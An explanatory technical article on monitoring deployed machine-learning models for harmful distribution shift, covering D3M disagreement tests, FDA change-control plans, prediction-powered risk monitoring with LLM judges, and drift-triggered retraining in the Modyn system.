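2. **Calibrate.** The developers draw a batch of, say, 50 cases from familiar data that they held out of training. For each case they sample scores from the bell curves, convert them into probabilities and pick an answer at random according to those probabilities. They do this 5,000 times, which gives 5,000 sets of answers for the batch. The highest share of answers in any set that differ from the model's own predictions is the maximum disagreement rate. Repeating the procedure on 1,000 batches gives a reference distribution of 1,000 rates.
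3. **Deploy.** The operator collects 50 new cases without labels and calculates their maximum disagreement rate in the same way. At a test level of 10%, D3M raises an alarm if the rate reaches the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

The random pick in the second step matters because only the last layer varies between samples. If the most likely answer were taken from each sample instead, nearly all the sets would match the model's predictions.

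Suppose the model is 90% confident in each of its predictions for 50 familiar patients. A sampled set then differs from the predictions on five patients on average, and the most extreme of 5,000 sets typically differs on about 14, or 28%. If the model is only 80% confident in its predictions for 50 new patients, the average rises to ten and the maximum to about 21, or 42%, so D3M would almost certainly raise an alarm.

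This calculation shows that D3M is close to the confidence-based methods. D3M has a temperature setting that can spread the probabilities out, but Nguyen and colleagues left it at 1 for both the heart disease and the hospital data. At that setting, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the model's prediction is exactly one minus the model's confidence in that prediction. So D3M raises an alarm when the model becomes less confident than it was on familiar data. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it compares new batches only with old ones. But if the model is confidently wrong about a new group of patients, D3M won't raise an alarm.

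### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised D3M, which searches through every model that does well on the training data and picks the one that contradicts the deployed model most. Nobody can run that search for a large network, which is why the working version samples answers instead. Their experiments show that it also samples models that would do poorly on the training data, so the guarantees hold only approximately. The proofs cover yes-or-no predictions and assume that:

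- the correct answer for any input is the same before and after the shift, which rules out concept shift;
- some model of the chosen type would get every case right;
- the cases in each batch are independent random draws;
- the inputs have shifted by a limited amount, and disagreement has risen by a large amount in comparison.

The last assumption can't hold for any real shift. The proof measures the shift by κ, an upper limit on how much the probability of any event has changed. Disagreement between two given models is an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ. But the proof requires a rise of at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's error rate on the old data.

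If the deployed model's accuracy falls while the correct answers stay the same, at least one model that does well on the old data must disagree with it more often than before, because a model that is always right would do so. More disagreement doesn't prove harm, though, because two models can disagree about patients over 85 while the deployed one is right about all of them.

If disagreement hasn't risen and there is enough training data, the idealised D3M's false alarm rate exceeds the test's chosen level by only a tiny amount, however many new cases the operator collects. This guarantee doesn't cover a shift that increases disagreement but leaves accuracy intact, and an alarm in that case would still be a false one for the hospital.

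The guarantee on detection depends on the deployed model's original error rate, ε. The number of new cases needed is proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any well-performing model shows. If ξ is 20 percentage points and ε is 4%, then ξ − 2ε is 12 points. If ε is 8%, it is only 4 points, and detection takes about nine times as many cases, other things being equal.

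A poor model can also make harm undetectable. If the deployed model has a high error rate, many other models perform as well on the old data, and some of them may already disagree with it more on the old data than any of them can on the new data. In that case the maximum disagreement doesn't rise, and D3M misses most harmful shifts no matter how many cases it is given.

### Tests on known failures

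Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three datasets in which models are known to do worse on the new data. The heart disease data contain nine measurements per patient, such as age and cholesterol. Models trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary were tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 small photographs collected to resemble an older set, CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, some with cancer. Its test images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

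The table shows the average share of batches that set off an alarm. For each dataset and batch size, ten models were trained, and each was tested on 100 random batches of new data. The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten models. The last column is for a version of Detectron that measures the uncertainty of its models' combined predictions instead of counting contradictions.

| Dataset | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (uncertainty) |
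|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
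| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On the tissue images, D3M nearly matches Detectron. On heart disease, its results vary widely from one trained model to the next, and it caught fewer batches when they held 20 patients than when they held 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the noise and suggest larger batches. With 200 cases per batch, D3M caught at least 99% of batches on all three datasets.

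The comparison is also biased in D3M's favor. Nguyen and colleagues give a test level of 10% for every method, but their Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. A test that allows more false alarms also detects more real shifts, so Detectron would probably score higher at 10%. The comparison also uses the disagreement version of Detectron, which is much weaker on heart disease than the other version.

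They also chose D3M's settings partly by how often it detected this shift. They then trained models until ten had a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and counted only those ten. A hospital could copy the false-alarm check, which requires only familiar data, but it couldn't tune the settings to a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### The hospital data

The main experiment used the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in a Canadian research network for general internal medicine. The model received about 900 inputs per patient, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours, and predicted death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained and validated it on records from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 through 2021, using batches of 200 patients.

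The model's performance hardly fell. The share of patients who died stayed between about 3% and 4.5%, peaking in the first half of 2020, when COVID-19 arrived. D3M rarely raised an alarm, and it gave fewer false alarms than the competing methods, several of which test for any change in the inputs. A hospital that retrained at every alarm from those methods would have retrained unnecessarily.

To create a harmful shift, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures in which the share of patients over 85 rose from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points. The death rate was 7.8% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger group. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M raised alarms. All the other methods did too, so the experiment doesn't show that D3M has any advantage over a simple test for changed inputs.

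The records from 2018 to 2021 contained no harmful shift, so they couldn't be used to test whether D3M detects harm that develops over time. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also have passed that part of the test. The age experiment did include a harmful shift, but the researchers created it by mixing two groups of patients. A hospital's patients usually change more gradually, and several things change at once.

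Harmful changes do occur over time in such hospitals. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. A label-free monitoring system detected shifts in patients' demographics, where they were admitted from and which laboratory tests they had. Updating the model when the system detected drift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. This result supports triggered updates, but it comes from a different monitoring system, so the gap in the evidence for D3M remains.

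### After an alarm

D3M outputs only a yes or a no, so it doesn't estimate how much accuracy has fallen or show whether a new model would do better. Nguyen and colleagues say an alarm could lead to retraining, a closer audit, or running a replacement model in the background without acting on its predictions. They suggest that hospitals log the alarms and have data stewards or a governance committee review them. Some review is necessary because weekly tests at a 10% level would produce about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

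A hospital can easily check this model's alarms by waiting for patient outcomes. In 2019 the seven hospitals together recorded about 100 patients a day, so an average one needed roughly two weeks to collect a batch of 200. Two weeks after the last admission, the hospital would know the outcome for every patient in the batch and could measure the model's accuracy. The alarm therefore comes at most about two weeks before that measurement. The same test would save far more time for a loan model whose labels take years, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one.

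Withdrawing the model is another possible response, but Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may worsen care for some patients, such as those at the one hospital out of four where a test rejects the model. They recommend collecting more varied training data instead of relying on alarms to keep a model away from the people for whom it works poorly.

### What a maker must fix before retraining a medical device

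A company that sells a predictor like this as a medical device in the United States can't simply retrain it after an alarm. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still need a new application even with an authorised plan.

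The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes and the performance the maker expects from them. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The third weighs the benefits and risks. According to the FDA Law Blog (2025), the plan should contain only a limited number of changes and state whether updates will be manual or automatic.

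For a retrained model, the protocol has to settle four things in advance:

- **Data:** how the maker will collect and manage the data for training and testing.
- **Retraining:** what the retraining is for, how it will proceed and, if particular events will trigger it, what they are.
- **Evaluation:** how the maker will test the new model, and what results it must achieve before release.
- **Updates:** how the new version will reach users.

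A D3M alarm could serve as a trigger in such a plan. The maker of the mortality predictor might commit to auditing 1,000 recent patients after any alarm, retraining if the model's performance has fallen by more than a stated amount, and releasing the new model only if it is at least as good as the old one in every age group. The alarm needs no labels and can shorten the wait before the maker starts work on a new model, but the audit and the final test both need labels. The FDA says that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites.

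The guidance is not binding, and makers may propose another approach that meets the law, but they must follow a plan once it is authorised. If a maker releases a significant change that departs from the plan, the FDA will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The maker may keep the old model after an alarm, because not using an authorised change doesn't count as a departure from the plan.

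## Checking a model continuously with a few labels: prediction-powered monitoring

An operator who tests a model every day risks a false alarm each time. At a test level of 0.05, daily tests of a model whose performance never changes will produce 0.05 × 365, or about 18, false alarms a year. If every alarm starts a retraining, the operator pays for about 18 retrainings that the model didn't need.

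Prediction-powered monitoring keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks. It needs true labels for only a small share of cases. A second model labels the rest, and the method uses the true labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

### Why ordinary tests fail under repeated checks

An ordinary test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, with a sample size chosen beforehand. If the operator runs a separate test on new data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% within two weeks.

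Rerunning a test on a sliding window of recent data causes the same problem. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, calls this the usual industry practice for monitoring language models that score other models' output. Li reran such a test at the 0.05 level after every new observation. On streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time for one dataset and 67% for another.

The operator could instead divide the 5% among all future checks. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, the level shrinks with the square of the number of checks, so the 100th check runs at a level of about 0.000003. The levels never add up to more than 5%, but by the 100th check only very strong evidence can raise an alarm. The scheme is stricter than necessary because the sample at the 100th check is nearly the same as at the 99th, so a false alarm at one usually comes with a false alarm at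 the other.

### Bounds that hold at every check

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that are all correct at once with high probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by this condition, where θₜ is the unknown quantity at time t and α is the tolerated chance of error:

P(for every t ≥ 1, θₜ lies in interval t) ≥ 1 − α

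An ordinary confidence interval meets a weaker condition: for every t, P(θₜ lies in interval t) ≥ 1 − α. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the only difference is whether "for every t" is inside or outside the probability. When it is inside, the operator can check the interval after each case and stop at any time, and the probability that any interval has been wrong is still at most α.

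The extra protection makes the intervals wider. For an error rate, one of the formulas of Howard and colleagues becomes:

observed error rate ± 0.85 × √[(log log 2t + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t]

After 1,000 cases, with α at 0.05, the margin is about 6.5 percentage points, while an ordinary interval has a margin of at most 3.1. After 10,000 cases, the margins are 2.1 and 1.0 points. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity matters most. Their tighter bounds need a computer but stay less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals.

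Some of the tightest bounds come from an imaginary betting game. Suppose an operator wants to test the claim that a model's error rate is at most 10%. The operator starts with $1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the game is fair, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game to at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore reject the claim at the 0.05 level as soon as the money reaches $20, however many cases that takes. If the true error rate is 30%, it typically takes about 20 cases.

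To get a lower bound on the error rate, the operator plays the game against each possible rate simultaneously. The bound is the lowest rate that the game hasn't yet ruled out.

### Sequential monitoring with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor from these bounds. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper bound, U, on the model's original error rate from held-out labelled cases.
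2. After each new labelled case, the operator updates a lower bound, Lₜ, on the running risk, which is the model's average error rate since monitoring began.
3. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance, the largest rise in error that the operator is willing to accept.

If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and there is at most a 2.5% chance that any lower bound is too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof doesn't restrict how the data may shift, so the monitor can also catch concept shift.

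The two bounds make the monitor cautious. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With that gap, a model with a measured error rate of 10% would have a U of 12.5%, and a tolerance of 5 points would put the alarm line at 17.5%. A rise to 16% would exceed the tolerance but probably never set off the alarm.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at 10 points and distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the alarm, although to a person this looks like the least harmful change.

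The running average also makes the monitor slow to detect a decline in a model that has worked well for a long time. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 days to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 1% false-alarm limit, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another method, whose expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

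### Replacing the labels with an error predictor

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted this monitor for settings where no new labels arrive. They train a second model, the error predictor, on labelled cases to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on an input. Its predictions are usually poor, but it only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest. They therefore flag cases whose predicted error is above a threshold, chosen to catch as many large errors as possible while at most about a fifth of the flags are wrong.

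Suppose the predictor flags 100 of 1,000 old cases, and 85 of those 100 have large errors. The 15 wrong flags make up 1.5% of all cases. If the predictor later flags 25% of new cases, the monitor subtracts 1.5 points to get a lower bound of 23.5% on the share with large errors, compared with 8.5% before. It then allows for chance and raises an alarm.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that wrong flags don't become more common than in the old data. If the deployed model gets all the extra flagged cases right, the share with large errors is still 8.5%, and the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their tests. In the other half, the share of wrong flags often rose by less than one percentage point, so they argue that the violations matter little. An operator without labels can't check whether the rise is also small under a new shift.

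The monitor raised few false alarms but missed many harmful shifts. On census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each state on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. In a comparison on health survey data, Detectron, the disagreement test, caught 98% of the harmful shifts with the largest batches, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor caught 74%, with 4% false alarms. An operator might prefer the error predictor if retraining is expensive, or Detectron if errors are dangerous.

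Like confidence-based estimates, this monitor misses pure concept shift, because the error predictor uses only the inputs.

### How prediction-powered monitoring works

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many guessed ones in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), uses prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

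The guesses, or synthetic labels, come from a second model. It can be a larger network, or a language model that acts as a judge of another model's answers. Suppose a company has 1,000 new cases without labels and 50 with true labels, all drawn at random from the same period. PPRM works as follows:

1. The judge supplies an answer for every case, including the 50 with true labels.
2. On the 1,000 unlabelled cases, the deployed model disagrees with the judge 12% of the time. This is a first estimate of its error rate.
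3. On the 50 labelled cases, the judge's answers put the error rate at 10%, but the true labels put it at 16%. The judge has therefore understated the error rate by 6 points.
4. The corrected estimate is 12% + 6 points = 18%.
5. PPRM averages these estimates over time, calculates a lower bound on the average that holds at every check, and raises an alarm if the bound exceeds U + ε.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is bad. A judge that is consistently wrong adds little error, because the labelled cases reveal its bias. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the operator's limit however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step come from the same population.

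PPRM can also rely on the judge only partly. It multiplies both of the judge's error rates by a number η, so the estimate becomes 16% + η × (12% − 10%). At η = 1 this is 18%, and at η = 0 it is 16%, the result from the true labels alone. PPRM sets η from recent steps, raising it when the judge's verdicts have closely matched the true ones. It can't use the current step's data for this, because that could bias the estimate.

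### Why a few labels still limit precision

The corrected estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 true labels would be, because the 6-point correction comes from only 50 cases. If the judge spotted five of the eight true errors in those 50 and raised no false objections, the correction has a 95% margin of about 6.6 points. Uncertainty in the 12% estimate from the unlabelled cases widens the total margin to about 6.9 points. A million unlabelled cases would reduce it only to about 6.6.

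The judge reduces the margin from about 10.2 points, using the 50 true labels alone, to 6.9. Matching that without a judge would take roughly 110 labels. But the lower bound is still near 11%, far below the 17.5% alarm line in the earlier example, so one such batch wouldn't raise an alarm. A confidence sequence would give an even lower bound.

A less accurate judge can make the margin wider than it would be without a judge. Suppose the judge again objects to five of the 50 answers, but only two of them are wrong. The correction is still 6 points, but the judge has now missed six errors and objected to three correct answers, and the margin grows to about 12 points. PPRM would lower η to about 0.2, which brings the margin to just under 10 points, barely narrower than without a judge.

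Relying on the judge has another drawback. A single step's estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, but the confidence sequence requires values between 0 and 1, so PPRM has to compress the estimates to fit. The judge speeds up detection only if the information it adds outweighs the loss from this compression.

### Three experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared PPRM with the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used the same true labels but no synthetic ones. In the image and language-model experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Unless stated otherwise, they allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This limit is loose. A company that replaced its model four times a year and restarted the monitor each time could expect up to one false alarm a year.

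In the image experiment, the deployed model sorted small photographs into ten categories, and a much deeper network supplied the synthetic labels. The researchers gradually added noise to the photographs, and the model's true error passed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm about 160 steps later, and the monitor that used only true labels did so about 200 steps later, so PPRM used 40 fewer labels. A label-free monitor developed by Schirmer and colleagues in 2025 raised no alarm during the experiment.

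The deployed model can also supply the synthetic labels. Its predictions always match the labels it generates, so counting errors is useless, and Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss that also depends on the model's confidence. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

**A language model.** The deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from five public tests, including medical exams. From step 200, the researchers mixed in questions that a larger model had failed, and the true error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Monitoring with true labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530. The table gives PPRM's average alarm step for each of five judges, with η fixed at 1 and with η adjusted from recent data.

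| Judge | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge was almost useless at full reliance, while GPT-4.1 shortened the delay by about a third. GPT-4.1 answered about 7,200 questions by step 450 and saved about 80 true labels. Leaving aside the benefit of an earlier alarm, using it saves money if a true label costs more than about 90 of its answers. In a separate test without harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step.

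In one test of prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), a base station with 16 antennas decoded signals from one phone. The receiver relied on an estimate of how signals reach the antennas, which goes out of date as the phone moves. Re-estimating too often wastes transmission time, but waiting too long causes decoding errors. The true labels came from pilots, which are symbols the receiver knows in advance. Each time step had one extra pilot for monitoring and 32 unlabeled data symbols, and the decoder supplied its own synthetic labels. As the angle of the signal drifted, PPRM raised the alarm earlier on average than a monitor that used only pilots.

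In these experiments the researchers created the shifts themselves, and the time saved was modest except with the best judges. The method still needed hundreds of true labels before it raised an alarm, so a team that can label only five cases a month would wait years.

An operator who prefers to check in batches can use GLIDE, a software library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). It has a similar monitor that can process, for example, one week's cases at a time. Its false-alarm guarantee is approximate, so each batch needs enough labels for the estimate to follow a bell curve.

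### When the judge changes

A judge is often a commercial model that its provider can update without notice. Such updates do little harm under PPRM, because every step brings new true labels and the correction immediately reflects the new judge's bias. But many companies treat a strong language model's scores as the truth and collect no new human labels. If an update makes the judge stricter, their product will seem to have gotten worse, and they may retrain a model that is working well.

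In Li's solution, people label a fixed set of cases, called anchors, once. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the judge's scores on them drift away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. If the product appears to decline and the anchors trigger an alarm within a set number of items, the monitor attributes the decline to the judge.

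With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, Li's monitor correctly identified a real change of judge version in all 60 runs on a dataset of chatbot answers. When Li told the judge to score more strictly, the monitor correctly identified the change in 110 of 120 runs, provided it waited up to 300 items before attributing the change to the product. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A company that uses such a monitor to trigger retraining therefore has to rescore anchors often enough to detect a new judge before it acts on an apparent decline.

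### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

PPRM's correction is right only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on labelled and unlabelled cases. Suppose 80% of a company's cases are routine and 20% are difficult. The judge understates the error rate by 2 points on routine cases and 22 points on difficult ones, or 6 points overall. If staff label only routine cases, the correction is 2 points instead of 6, and the estimate in the earlier example is 14% instead of 18%. Labelling more routine cases would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

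If staff label equal numbers of routine and difficult cases, the company can repair the estimate by reweighting the labelled cases to match the real mix, as in PAPE. This brings the correction back to 6 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such repairs usually require that the selection of cases for labelling depends only on information the company has recorded, and that every kind of case has a real chance of being labelled. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing estimators have no general way to handle differences between labelled and unlabelled inputs, and proposes corrected ones.

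Weights can't help if some kinds of case never get a label. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) tested a classifier of clothing photographs that also had to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. The error estimate reached the target precision with labels for both upright and rotated images, but never with labels for upright images alone, however many the researchers allowed. A lender faces the same problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that prediction-powered inference doesn't handle outcomes that are missing because of past decisions.

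The safest design is to draw a small random sample from all cases and label all of it. For a fraud team, this means calling some cardholders whose payments look ordinary, which uses up calls that might have caught a fraud.

### When the labels arrive late

Late labels delay the alarm but don't necessarily break the guarantee. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a related kind of monitor can process labels in the order they arrive, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. The hospital mortality labels violate this condition because deaths enter the records sooner than survivals. The hospital can avoid this problem by waiting until every patient in a batch has a label.

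If labels take 90 days to arrive, the operator can run the whole calculation on cases from 90 days ago, which gives a valid but outdated estimate. The operator can instead apply the correction from those cases to today's unlabelled cases, which assumes that the judge's bias hasn't changed since. The judge could easily miss new kinds of fraud that the deployed model also misses, and the estimate of the model's error would then be too low.

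Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for labels that arrive only at every k-th step. It uses prediction-powered estimates at the steps with labels and a label-free lower bound at the others. In an image experiment, it still raised the alarm earlier than a monitor that used only true labels. The label-free part depends on an assumption about how often its error signal is wrong, similar to the one Amoukou and colleagues make, which the operator can't verify at the steps without labels.

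## Retraining when the inputs change: the Modyn system on school portraits and paper titles

Prediction-powered monitoring needs a regular supply of new true labels. Without them, an operator can still compare current inputs with those from when the model was last trained, and retrain when the two differ enough. *Modyn*, an open-source platform that researchers at ETH Zurich built with colleagues in Copenhagen and Munich, offers this kind of trigger for images and text. Its developers compared this trigger with fixed schedules and triggers based on measured accuracy, using the Yearbook portraits and titles of arXiv papers.

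### Comparing two windows of data

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel reveals little, because moving a face slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. Modyn compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Similar inputs usually get similar lists. The trigger works in four steps:

1. When the model trains, Modyn stores the latest window of inputs as the reference.
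2. As new inputs arrive, it keeps a second window of the most recent ones.
3. After a set number of new examples, such as 250, it computes embeddings for both windows with the newest model and measures the distance between the windows.
4. If the distance is large enough, the model trains again, and the current window becomes the new reference.

*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes the same design for predicting quality in sintering, an industrial process. The choice of reference data matters when drift is slow. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tests a trigger that compares each batch of 50 malicious programs with the batch just before it. If the programs change slowly, this trigger measures only the small change between consecutive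 batches, even when the data have moved far since the last training. Comparing each batch with data from the last training would measure the total change.

### Two measures of distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity score for every pair of embeddings. The usual score is e^(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ sets how quickly the score falls. Identical embeddings score 1. With σ = 1, a pair at distance 1 scores 0.37 and a pair at distance 2 scores 0.02. The measure is then:

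MMD² = average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

Suppose pairs within each window have an average similarity of 0.6. If nothing has changed, pairs with one member from each window also average 0.6, and MMD² is 0. If the mixed pairs average only 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, an analyst can pool the two windows, split the cases at random into two new windows, and repeat this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

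The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. Suppose 40% of last year's loan applicants earned less than $30,000, compared with 55% of this year's. If the gap is no wider at any other income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.15. The test signals a change when this distance is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of that size.

An embedding of 512 numbers produces 512 such distances, and testing each one separately leads to more false alarms, as daily checks do. An operator can combine the distances into one number, but Modyn's developers note that nobody has worked out the best way to do so. They chose MMD, which gives one distance for the whole embedding and did best in their first trials.

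MMD can miss drift in tabular data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily monitoring of census records with 14 inputs and raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years. With default settings, MMD almost never detected the change, probably because altering one column out of 14 barely changes the overall distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to each column, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on 29 of 30 days with 100 cases a day and no drift.

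### Fixed thresholds and an automatic rule

With a fixed threshold, Modyn retrains whenever the distance exceeds a number the operator chose. The developers tried thresholds between 0.05 and 0.09 on the portraits, but the one they report for arXiv was 0.0005, at least a hundred times smaller. A threshold that suits one dataset can therefore be useless on another, and finding a good one takes trial runs on old labelled data. Other detectors have the same problem. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), one Kolmogorov–Smirnov trigger detected no drift in data from Alibaba, so its model did no better than one that never retrained. Two others signalled drift constantly in data from Google.

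Modyn's automatic rule, AutoDrift, needs no such number. It keeps the last 15 distances and starts retraining when a new one falls in their top 5%. With only 15 values, the new distance must be about as large as the largest of them.

Because the rule is relative, it also triggers retraining when the inputs are not changing. If the distances only fluctuated at random, the newest of 16 would be the largest about once in every 16 checks. About 30,000 portraits remained after a warm-up period, so a check after every 250 would mean about 120 checks and seven or eight unnecessary retrainings. To some extent, the rule therefore works like a retraining schedule.

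### Results on the portraits

The version of Yearbook in these experiments runs from 1930 to 2013 and has 33,431 training portraits. At each training, the model continued from its previous state and learned only from the portraits that had arrived since the last training. For each stretch of years, the developers scored the model in service at the time. This selects one entry from each column of a performance matrix, and the policy's score is the average of those entries. They began counting once every policy had trained at least once, so yearly retraining counts as 75 trainings, not 84.

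| Policy | Trainings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Automatic drift rule | 14 | 92.7% |
| Best fixed drift threshold | 8 | 90.1% |
| Same threshold, window five times as long | 3 | 88% |

Compared with yearly retraining, the automatic rule saved 61 trainings and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Retraining every three years achieved most of that saving without a drift detector, with 49 fewer trainings and a loss of 0.3 points. A five-year schedule comes closest to the automatic rule in number of trainings. It would train about 15 times over the same period, and it reached 92.4% accuracy. The rule was about 0.3 points more accurate, a difference small enough to be noise.

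The schedules had the benefit of hindsight. The developers point out that they chose the intervals from experience with the dataset, whereas the drift rules use only the incoming data. In 1930, nobody could have known that a model of school portraits would last three years and not three months.

The fixed threshold gave the clearest example of well-timed retraining. A model trained on portraits up to 1954 stayed in service until 1968, when the distance passed the threshold and triggered retraining. Older models lose much of their accuracy on portraits from the 1970s, so the policy replaced the model shortly before the drop, without using any labels. But it retrained so rarely that its average accuracy was 3 points below that of yearly retraining.

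The developers also tested performance triggers, which retrain when accuracy on the latest 250 labelled portraits falls below a limit. Higher limits generally led to more trainings and better accuracy. The one exception was that a limit of 80% beat a limit of 85%, because it fired slightly later and the resulting model happened to be better for a long time. An early trigger can mean training before enough of the new data has arrived.

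### Results on paper titles

The arXiv experiment used about two million titles from 1990 to 2024, which a small language model sorted into 172 categories. An answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's first two guesses. Accuracy declines slowly, with no sudden drop like the one on the 1970s portraits.

The automatic rule reached 73.8% with 30 trainings. The fixed threshold of 0.0005 reached 70% with 6 trainings, which almost matched a five-year schedule. A fixed threshold offered no advantage over scheduled retraining for drift this gradual.

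With performance triggers, the number of trainings depended heavily on the accuracy limit. The system trained the model 154 times with a limit of 75% and only 12 times with a limit of 70%. The likely reason is that even a newly trained model often scored below 75%, which immediately met the condition for retraining again. An operator who sets such a limit needs to know what accuracy a new model can reach, as well as what accuracy the business wants.

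### What the number of trainings leaves out

The *Modyn* experiments measure resource use by the number of trainings, because the developers shared their machine with other users and couldn't rely on running times. Each portrait or title entered exactly one training, so every policy trained on the same number of examples and needed about the same computation for learning itself. Fewer trainings save the work that each one requires regardless of its size, such as starting the job and checking the new model before release. The count omits the computation that the drift detector needs for its embeddings and distances.

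A team that trains from scratch on all past data each time would save much more computation. If the trainings were evenly spaced, 14 of them would process about a fifth as many examples as 75.

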